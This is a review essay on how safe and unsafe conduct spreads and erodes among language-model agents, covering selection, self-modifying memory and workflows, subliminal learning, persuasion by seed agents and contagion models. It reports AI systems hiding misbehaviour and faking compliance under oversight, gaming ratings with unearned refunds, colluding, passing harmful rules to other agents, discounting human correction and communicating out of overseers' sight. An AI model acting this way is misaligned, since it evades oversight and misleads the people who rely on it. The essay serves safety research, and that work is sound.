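In the 2024 simulation by Vallinder and Hughes, the richer half of the agents survive each generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource, and a generation lasts 12 rounds. In every round, a donor gives up some of its units and the recipient gets twice that number. The agents swap roles from round to round and never meet the same partner twice, so a recipient can't give units back to its donor.

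A generous donor lowers its chances of survival both by losing units and by enriching a rival. Generosity can still be worthwhile if donors favour recipients with a good reputation. In a standard model of such games, helping only those who have helped others is stable when q · b > c, where b is the recipient's gain, c is the donor's loss and q is the chance of knowing the recipient's record. Here b is twice c, so q must exceed one half. This strategy is vulnerable to agents that help everyone. They do just as well while all the others are generous, but once they are common, selfish agents go unpunished and spread again.

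In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with the highest average resources, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free riders, including checking how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others. When agents could spend resources to punish one another, only Claude's scores rose. GPT-4o agents became less trusting over the generations.

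The selection rule was the same for all three models, so it can't alone explain whether cooperation survived. Results also varied between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies the first generation happened to write. All three models date from 2024, and their ranking can't be used to predict how currently deployed models would compare.

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied cooperation in reinforcement learners that choose their own partners. Populations of 16 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent earns 4 points for defecting against a cooperator and two cooperators earn 3 each. Selfish agents learned from these points. Others learned instead from a moral reward, which could, for example, subtract 5 for defecting against an agent that had just cooperated. Some of the moral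 types led selfish agents to cooperate more.

The extra point gives the cooperative moral agents no incentive to defect, because none of them learns simply to maximise its own points. One type, for example, learns from both players' combined points, which total 6 when both cooperate but only 4 when it defects against a cooperator. However, no agent leaves the population. If an experimenter copied agents according to their points, the moral ones would again have to compete with agents that take the extra point whenever they can.

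### Agents that update themselves

Language-model agents can also change without selection between agents, by adding to their own memory, tools or instructions. These changes belong to the second term of the Price equation.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) changed only the agent's prompt. After each decision, their program adds the agent's choice and reward to a history that the agent reads before deciding again. The agent can solve maths problems directly or use a coding tool, which deducts 0.5 more from its reward. A correct answer earns 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so using the tool raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one.

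The researchers trained two versions of a small Qwen model to use the tool when appropriate, one on pairs of good and bad answers (DPO) and the other by reinforcement learning with a bonus for using the tool (GRPO). They then gave each agent a growing number of easy problems before testing it on hard ones.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start → after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, start → after five rounds |
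|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% → 47% | 33% → 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% → 25% | 55% → 50% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59% → 29% | 62% → 49% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57% → 17% | 59% → 45% |

The model rewarded for using the tool ended up using it least. This is good evidence that a few rounds of experience can override a trained habit without any change to the model's weights. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, since the DPO model's accuracy fluctuated by about nine points between rounds. The overridden habit was also tool use rather than a safety rule. The agents learned something true about easy problems and wrongly applied it to hard ones.

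A second test comes closer to safe conduct. Eight agents decide at the same time whether to collude. Colluders' capital grows by 20% if at least four agents collude and shrinks by 20% otherwise. The other agents' capital stays the same. Training against collusion cut the starting rate of collusion from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO, but the rates rose again over three rounds in which every agent saw the others' choices and results.

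The incentives explain much of this. An agent gains on average by colluding when the chance that at least three of the other seven will join is above 50%. If each agent colludes independently at the DPO rate, that chance is 87%. At the GRPO rate it is 48%, so a few more colluders are enough to make colluding worthwhile. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures made the agents less likely to collude.

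Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how changes to an agent's memory, workflow, model and tools each affected its safety. The clearest before-and-after figures are for memory and workflow, where they tested how often the agent refused to write harmful code.

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals after a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
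| Memory: strategies from three rounds of ordinary coding tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow: 20 rounds of optimisation for coding performance | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the memory experiment, the model's weights stayed the same and the agent read its saved strategies before each request. The original agent had no saved strategies in its prompt, so part of the drop might come from reading a lot of coding advice rather than from anything specific the agent had learned. The warning, which told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, reversed about a quarter of the drop.

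The workflow experiment does involve selection, because the program kept the version with the best coding results. That version generates three answers and combines them, favouring more detailed answers. If each answer independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three will be refusals 4.8% of the time, which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The model may have refused as often as before, while the selected workflow discarded its refusals whenever it also had a harmful answer.

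Changing the model itself also reduced safety. In one experiment, models set themselves coding problems and trained on the solutions. Their safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, even though none of the training data was explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

Another kind of memory led to sudden changes. A customer service agent behaved safely until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began offering refunds to get good ratings. In a related test with 40 hand-written memories, leading models chose the unsafe shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but never without the memories. The test shows that agents will follow misleading memories, but because the researchers wrote them, it doesn't measure how often agents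 would create such memories.

The results for tools are less relevant to whether safe conduct lasts, because there are no earlier measurements to compare them with and the agents may have been equally careless from the start. On average, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases, and the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of programs containing hidden malicious code. Telling agents to check whether a program was safe raised the best model's rejection rate to 69%.

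### Selecting for safe conduct directly

Developers decide which agents to copy, so they could refuse to copy unsafe ones. In the first example of this section, careless agents decline if a test removes more than one sixth of them in each generation. If the test also wrongly removes a tenth of the careful agents, it has to remove more than a quarter of the careless ones for them to decline. A test could miss most of the careless agents and still meet either threshold.

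However, such a test also selects agents that can pass it without being careful. Suppose a few careless agents hide their carelessness, which leaves them with 1.15 successors each instead of 1.2, and the test never catches them. Once the test removes more than about 4% of openly careless agents, those that hide their carelessness leave more successors than those that don't. If one agent in a thousand hides its carelessness at the start, and the test eliminates the openly careless ones, the hidden careless agents make up more than half the population after 50 generations, though the test results would look excellent throughout.

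Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar conclusion from a larger mathematical model. In their model, penalties must be strong enough to discourage harmful behaviour, but if evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties make faking compliance or evading control more attractive. They cite a 2025 experiment that penalised language models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

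Lo and Zhao also ask what would favour helpful AI systems if developers imposed no controls. Copies of a model share weights and computers, so they can all fail together, and people then decide which systems to restore. If people restore the ones that helped them, helping protects a system from permanent loss. This protection fails if people can't tell which systems helped, or if the systems can restore themselves. People may also stop checking, because checking takes individual effort while everyone shares the benefit. And conduct that developers established through control can erode once the control ends. These results come from a theoretical model, without data from real AI systems, but the GRPO agents in the tool experiment show the same erosion on a small scale. Training rewarded them for using the tool, and the habit faded once nothing rewarded it.

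A test of present conduct could also miss that an agent is losing its ability to learn from correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe an agent that learns from task reward and human correction and can rewrite how it learns. If correction tends to lower its reward, it may gradually give correction less weight. It would still pass familiar tests, but the same number of corrections would change it less and less. Their argument is mostly theoretical, but it suggests a practical check in which each generation gets the same batch of corrections and developers measure how far its conduct improves on new cases. In the earlier example, a developer could use this check to see whether teaching still converts one sixth of the careless newcomers.

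Developers can avoid much of the problem by removing the advantage of carelessness, for instance by repairing a scorer that accepts shortcuts. If careless agents then leave only as many successors as careful agents, selection no longer favours them. Agents that hide their carelessness would leave about 0.95 times as many and slowly disappear. But developers can only repair the shortcuts they know about, and agents that hide their carelessness also hide the shortcuts they use.

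## How safe and unsafe conduct spreads between agents

In the previous section's example, careless agents became less common when teaching converted more than one sixth of the careless newcomers. But carelessness can also spread between agents, so the outcome depends on which kind of conduct spreads more easily. An agent may pick up another's conduct by training on its outputs, by hearing its arguments and seeing its example, or by acting on messages and unfinished work received from it.

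### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that those outputs never mention. In one experiment, a model that preferred cats wrote lists of random numbers, and a model trained on those lists began to prefer cats too. They also tested training on computer code and written reasoning, and on the outputs of misaligned models, whose conduct went against their developers' intentions.

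van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment in five steps:

1. An instruction tells one copy of a model that it loves, say, pandas. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
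4. Another copy of the same model, the student, trains on these lists without ever seeing the instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal. They compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on lists from a copy that had no such instruction.

The effect can be large. After training on lists from a teacher that admired Donald Trump, Qwen students named him in about 78% of their answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect is inconsistent. Qwen students became less likely to choose dogs, elephants and tigers after training on lists from teachers that loved those animals. Google's Gemma picked up less of its teachers' preferences than Qwen did, and the French model Ministral picked up almost none. Preferences spread less well through chess moves than through numbers.

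A better filter would probably not have helped. A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's lists from the control's did little better than guessing. However, the instruction also told the teacher to express its love for the animal in its answers, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a teacher passes on a trait that nobody asks it to express. Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that had acquired their trait through training.

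The student can change in ways that the developer isn't looking for. Qwen normally refuses to name a favourite politician 20% to 25% of the time, and students of the politician-loving teachers refused less often. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and found that as students picked up the teacher's preference, their preferences for similar things tended to rise too. A test for only the teacher's known trait could miss both kinds of change.

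### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues explain the transfer by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ to those weights. Its outputs on the unrelated data then change by about J · Δ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to match these outputs, its own weights change by

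η · Jᵀ · J · Δ

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this change by Δ gives η · |J · Δ|², which is never negative. The student's first step therefore moves it in the teacher's direction, unless the trait left no trace at all in the data.

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's preference from unrelated data. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for cats equals *b*, and the number it writes equals *a* + *b*. The teacher has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so it writes 1 instead of 0. A student that learns to write 1 changes both weights equally and ends with *a* = *b* = 0.5. This gives it half the teacher's preference for cats, though its training data contained nothing about cats. In an unrelated model, the preference might depend on *a* − *b* instead, and the same training would leave it at 0.

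*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version of the experiment with a small image-recognition network. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. It also has "ghost" outputs that nobody trains, which change anyway because they depend on the same inner layers. The student trains only to reproduce the ghost outputs on random noise. It gains some of the teacher's skill without being given any digits or labels.

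The argument covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not keep moving the student towards the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. A larger change in the teacher makes the trait easier to detect in the outputs, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of it. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed 100 runs of the digit experiment and found evidence that the student's steps stay aligned long enough to matter.

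### Conditions under which the transfer fails

Researchers disagree about how far subliminal learning depends on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a popular shortcut that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. A preference for a given animal transferred most strongly at some middle rank and weakly at very low or high ones. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights directly.

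The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. The table shows how often Qwen students chose wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves. Without this training, Qwen chose wolves 8.9% of the time.

| Prompt during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
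| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

When the test prompt differs from the training prompt, the result is much the same whichever prompt the student trained with, so it probably reflects the test prompt rather than anything the student learned. A tester who used a different prompt could easily miss a trait that users would see every day.

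*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in three models when it trained all the weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA, including between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and designs. It used base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

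One reliable case of transfer between unrelated models is enough to show that transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, though it may be weaker or less common without one. Choosing a student from a different model family therefore looks like a sensible precaution, but it may not always prevent transfer.

Altering the data may work better than filtering it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. Removing only the examples that carry the signal is harder. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each part of the data contributes to the trait. The methods usually found the most influential parts, but training on the parts they rated least influential sometimes passed on as much of the trait as training on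 a random selection.

The theory does not favour unsafe traits over safe ones. In the two-weight model, *b* could also stand for caution. But developers can teach caution openly, with examples they have checked, so they gain little if it also spreads through a hidden channel. The hidden channel makes more difference to the spread of carelessness, because a filter would remove open examples of it.

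### One cooperative agent among others

Agents can also change one another's conduct without any training. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed one agent that had been trained to cooperate in a group of agents whose weights they did not change. They call the trained agent's effect on the others "alignment propagation".

In the game, two teams of five language-model agents meet for ten rounds. Each team's members speak in turn, then vote to play Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). Each team gains 3 points if both play Black and loses 3 if both play Red. If only one team plays Red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma between teams. Three of the rounds count 3, 5 and 10 times as much, which makes betrayal more tempting.

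Hsing and colleagues produced the cooperative agent, or "seed", as follows:

1. They compared seven models and chose Kimi-K2, whose games earned the two teams an average of 127 points out of a possible 150.
2. Kimi-K2 played 10,000 simulated games in five settings, such as climate policy and vaccine sharing. Its instructions told it to answer its teammates' arguments and to stand by its principles after a betrayal.
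3. The researchers kept only responses that chose Black and justified it by the common good.
4. They trained Qwen3-14B, which had averaged 25 points, on these responses.

In settings the seed had not trained on, teams of five ordinary Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with a seed raised the cooperation rate to 62.2%.

Some of that gain comes from the seed's own vote. If the ordinary agents voted independently, each would have to choose Black about 36% of the time to produce the original rate. Adding one certain vote for Black would then raise the team's rate to 45%, even if the seed persuaded nobody. The rest of the gain, about 17 points, is a better estimate of the seed's influence, although agents that discuss a decision don't vote independently.

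When the researchers let the seed announce its vote but give no reasons, cooperation fell to 38%. They conclude that cooperation depends on the seed's arguments. However, teams with three or four such seeds cooperated only half the time, although three votes are enough to decide the team's choice. The seeds themselves must often have voted Red, so preventing them from giving reasons changed how they voted as well as how they influenced others.

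Larger teams give better evidence of persuasion, because the seed agent's own vote is a smaller share of the total. In teams of fifteen, a single seed agent raised cooperation from 52% to 100% in a trade dispute and from 60% to 98% in a dispute over computer chips. In teams of five, cooperation rose from 32% to 36% in the trade dispute and from 38% to 80% in the chip dispute. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the size of the effect in small teams is uncertain. A control agent trained on general reasoning also raised cooperation, from 25% to 41%, but adding more of them didn't raise it further.

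Seeds also influenced other models. One seed raised cooperation among Llama agents from 62–70% to 90–94%, depending on the setting. Mistral agents responded less consistently.

### Where agents meet in pairs

Hsing and colleagues then moved the seeds to Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents must trade sugar and spice to survive. Populations of only trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, even when instructed to exploit others, while untrained populations completed 21.6%. The training carried over to a very different task, but the result doesn't show that cooperation spread, because no population contained both trained and untrained agents.

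A further test did mix trained agents with neutral ones. The table shows the success of trades between two neutral agents.

| Share of trained agents | Whole run | Steps 61 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

The neutral agents completed 76% to 83% of their trades with trained partners, but they treated one another no better until trained agents made up about half the population. Even then, the improvement came late. In the team game, every teammate hears each argument, whereas an agent in Sugarscape meets one partner at a time and may have lost trust in others before it meets enough cooperative ones.

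### Whether bad examples are stronger

Hsing and colleagues also trained a seed to argue for defection. One such seed reduced cooperation among Llama agents from 62% to 13%, which is 79% of the possible fall. A cooperative seed had raised it from 62% to 90% in the abstract version of the game, or 74% of the possible rise. On this evidence, a persuasive agent spreads cooperation and defection about equally well. The 62% baseline varied a lot between runs, so this comparison would not reveal a small difference.

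The game's rewards favour defection, but the discussion lets the seeds appeal to principle. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less time to make their case. Three players talked for one turn in each of five rounds and then chose whether to cooperate. In some games, all three had an ordinary instruction to play competitively, while in others one was benevolent and one malicious.

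The ordinary player answered questionnaires about its attitudes before and after each game. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often it gave Machiavellian answers, which approve of manipulating others.

| Model | With two ordinary players | With one benevolent and one malicious player |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 |
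| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 |

In two of the models, the malicious companion clearly had more influence than the benevolent one. The other two models hardly reacted to the change of companion. This is only moderate evidence that malicious companions have more influence in some models, because the games reward exploitation, which gives the malicious player's attitude an advantage. The questionnaires also measure what an agent says, which may differ from how it would act.

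Repeating the agents' original instructions before each turn made DeepSeek and Llama worse, possibly because the instructions began by telling the agent that it was a competitive game player. Adding statements of the good attitudes the model had expressed before the game prevented most of the change.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes conduct spreading between agents in a looser setting. For two weeks, twenty researchers tested agents that had email, chat and files that stored their memories and instructions. In one case, someone asked an agent called Doug to teach another, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's first commands failed because Mira had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Doug then suggested several workarounds, one of which worked, and explained how to set up a browser for later tasks.

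In another case, a researcher separately asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the two later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira, without being asked, that the request looked like an attempt to manipulate them. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with such requests from that person.

Agents also passed on unsafe conduct. An outsider persuaded one agent to adopt a harmful set of rules, and that agent then shared them with another without being prompted. Agreement between agents could also create false confidence. Doug and Mira once rejected a suspicious message and congratulated each other, but both had checked it through the account that the message said was compromised. These are single cases, chosen because they were interesting, so they can't show which kind of conduct spreads more often.

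### The contagion threshold

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, treat unsafe conduct like an infection that passes between agents in the course of their work. The agents' weights never change. The model has three processes:

- Onset. At each decision, an agent has a small probability p of starting on a forbidden course by itself.
- Contagion. An affected agent passes its plan to others at a rate λ, and each of them adopts it with probability q.
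- Recovery. Affected agents correct themselves, or someone isolates or restarts them, at a rate γ. An agent therefore stays affected for 1/γ on average.

The average number of new cases that one affected agent causes, while nearly all the others are still unaffected, is

R₀ = (λ / γ) · q

Suppose an affected agent contacts two others an hour and stays affected for three hours, so it makes six contacts. If one contact in four adopts the plan, each case causes 1.5 new ones, and the plan reaches about 58 new agents in the tenth round of transmission alone. If each affected agent makes only three contacts, each case causes 0.75 new ones, and the plan dies out after an average of four cases, including the first. Halving the chance of adoption or the time to recovery would have the same effect.

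Even when R₀ is 1.5, an outbreak can die out by chance. If it starts with one agent and the six contacts respond independently, this happens about a third of the time.

Making onset rarer doesn't change the threshold. If p, the chance of onset per decision, is one in 10,000, a population that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one onset. Halving p cuts this to 39%, but any outbreak that starts spreads just as far.

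Wu and colleagues measured how readily an agent continues another agent's unsafe work. In each of 20 scenarios, they gave an agent a legitimate task, a direct harmful request, or unfinished work that was leading towards the same harmful act. The table shows how often the agent carried out the act. Wu and colleagues did not estimate λ, γ or R₀, which would require recording contacts and recoveries in a working population.

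| Model | Legitimate task | Harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents that almost never started anything harmful often completed something harmful that someone else had started. The difference between the last two columns is convincing for DeepSeek, where nine scenarios changed for the worse and none for the better. For Qwen, the difference is one scenario. The figures for legitimate tasks are weak evidence of how often agents start something harmful, since an agent that did no harm in 20 scenarios could still have a true rate of up to 14%.

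If adoption in a real population were as high as 55%, two contacts per affected agent would be enough to cross the threshold. But the researchers used a specially modified model to write the unfinished work, and ordinary messages may be less persuasive. An agent that does something harmful may also not pass the idea on. The experiment does not give a recovery rate, because some agents that did no harm had only stalled or run out of time.

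Limiting contact between agents requires knowing where it can occur. Wu and colleagues showed that supposedly separate runs in one public coding system could exchange data over a shared default network. Another system prevented this by giving each run its own network. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found their own way to communicate, so assigning agents separate tasks doesn't guarantee that it isolates them.

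### Measured outbreaks

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated the spread of harmful instructions among agents. Each agent affected early on passed the instructions to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. This number later fell below 1 as fewer unaffected agents remained. The estimates are rough because each model had only three runs and 19 to 30 early cases.

The spread was also very uneven, which an average R₀ does not show. Among agents affected early enough to pass the conduct on, 43% affected nobody, while the fifth that affected the most others caused 62% of later cases. Protecting the few agents that many others read could limit the spread more than cutting everyone's contacts by the same amount.

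*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted an epidemic model to alarm spreading through a simulated crowd of language-model agents. The model reproduced the overall course fairly well. For individual runs, the rates of spread and recovery were hard to pin down separately, but their ratio was more stable. In such a model, if agents can be affected repeatedly, the share that stays affected settles at

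1 − 1/R₀

A ratio of 2 leaves half the population alarmed, however quickly agents catch and lose their alarm. We can therefore infer the ratio from the final level of alarm, but not the two rates. The data gave no sign that alarm needed a critical number of alarmed agents before it could spread. Cooperation in Sugarscape seemed to need such a critical number, so a model that fits alarm may not fit a norm that requires agents to give something up.

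Safe conduct can spread through the same messages as unsafe conduct, so cutting contact is less effective than the formula suggests. In Wu and colleagues' model, agents recover at a fixed rate, but warnings can also lead to recovery, as when Mira changed its policy because Doug had warned it. Suppose warnings from careful agents account for half of all recoveries. Halving contact then halves the rate of transmission, but it also halves the warnings, so affected agents stay affected a third longer and R₀ falls from 1.5 to 1.0 instead of to 0.75. Blocking unintended channels while keeping those that carry corrections open would avoid some of this loss.

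### What outlasts the session

The main difference between the channels is that messages and arguments change only an agent's prompt, while training changes its weights.

| Where the change is | How long it lasts | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Until the session ends | One agent |
| Saved files | Until someone deletes or corrects them | Every agent that reads them |
| Weights | Until further training reverses it | Every copy of the model |

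To test how long the seeds' influence lasts within a game, Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with ordinary agents once a team was cooperating steadily. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams with one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams with three. It stayed far above the usual 24.8%, but the researchers chose teams that were already cooperating, and the remaining agents could still see the outcome of the previous round. Those agents may have been continuing a successful pattern rather than following a norm they had accepted. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the same agents in a new game.

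Restarting an agent removes both unsafe conduct and lessons in caution that exist only in its prompt. Mira's decision to refuse suspicious requests would survive a restart only if Mira had saved it in a file. Without such a file, the restarted agent falls back on the tendencies in its weights.

Unsafe conduct also spreads through the files agents write. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), misaligned behaviour carried over into a later session in every model tested. For the ten models with full results, this happened in 21% to 85% of runs. Developers who restart agents after an incident therefore also need to check the files those agents wrote.

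Conduct in a session can also enter a model's weights if developers train on records of agents' work. The cooperative seed was made this way. Kimi-K2 made its arguments in simulated games, and Qwen learned them in training and then repeated them to its teammates in new games. A developer who trained on records from careless agents might filter out every visible violation. But hidden traits pass most readily between copies of the same model, so if those agents were copies of the model being trained, one population's bad habits could still reach every copy of the next model. None of these experiments followed a trait through that whole process.
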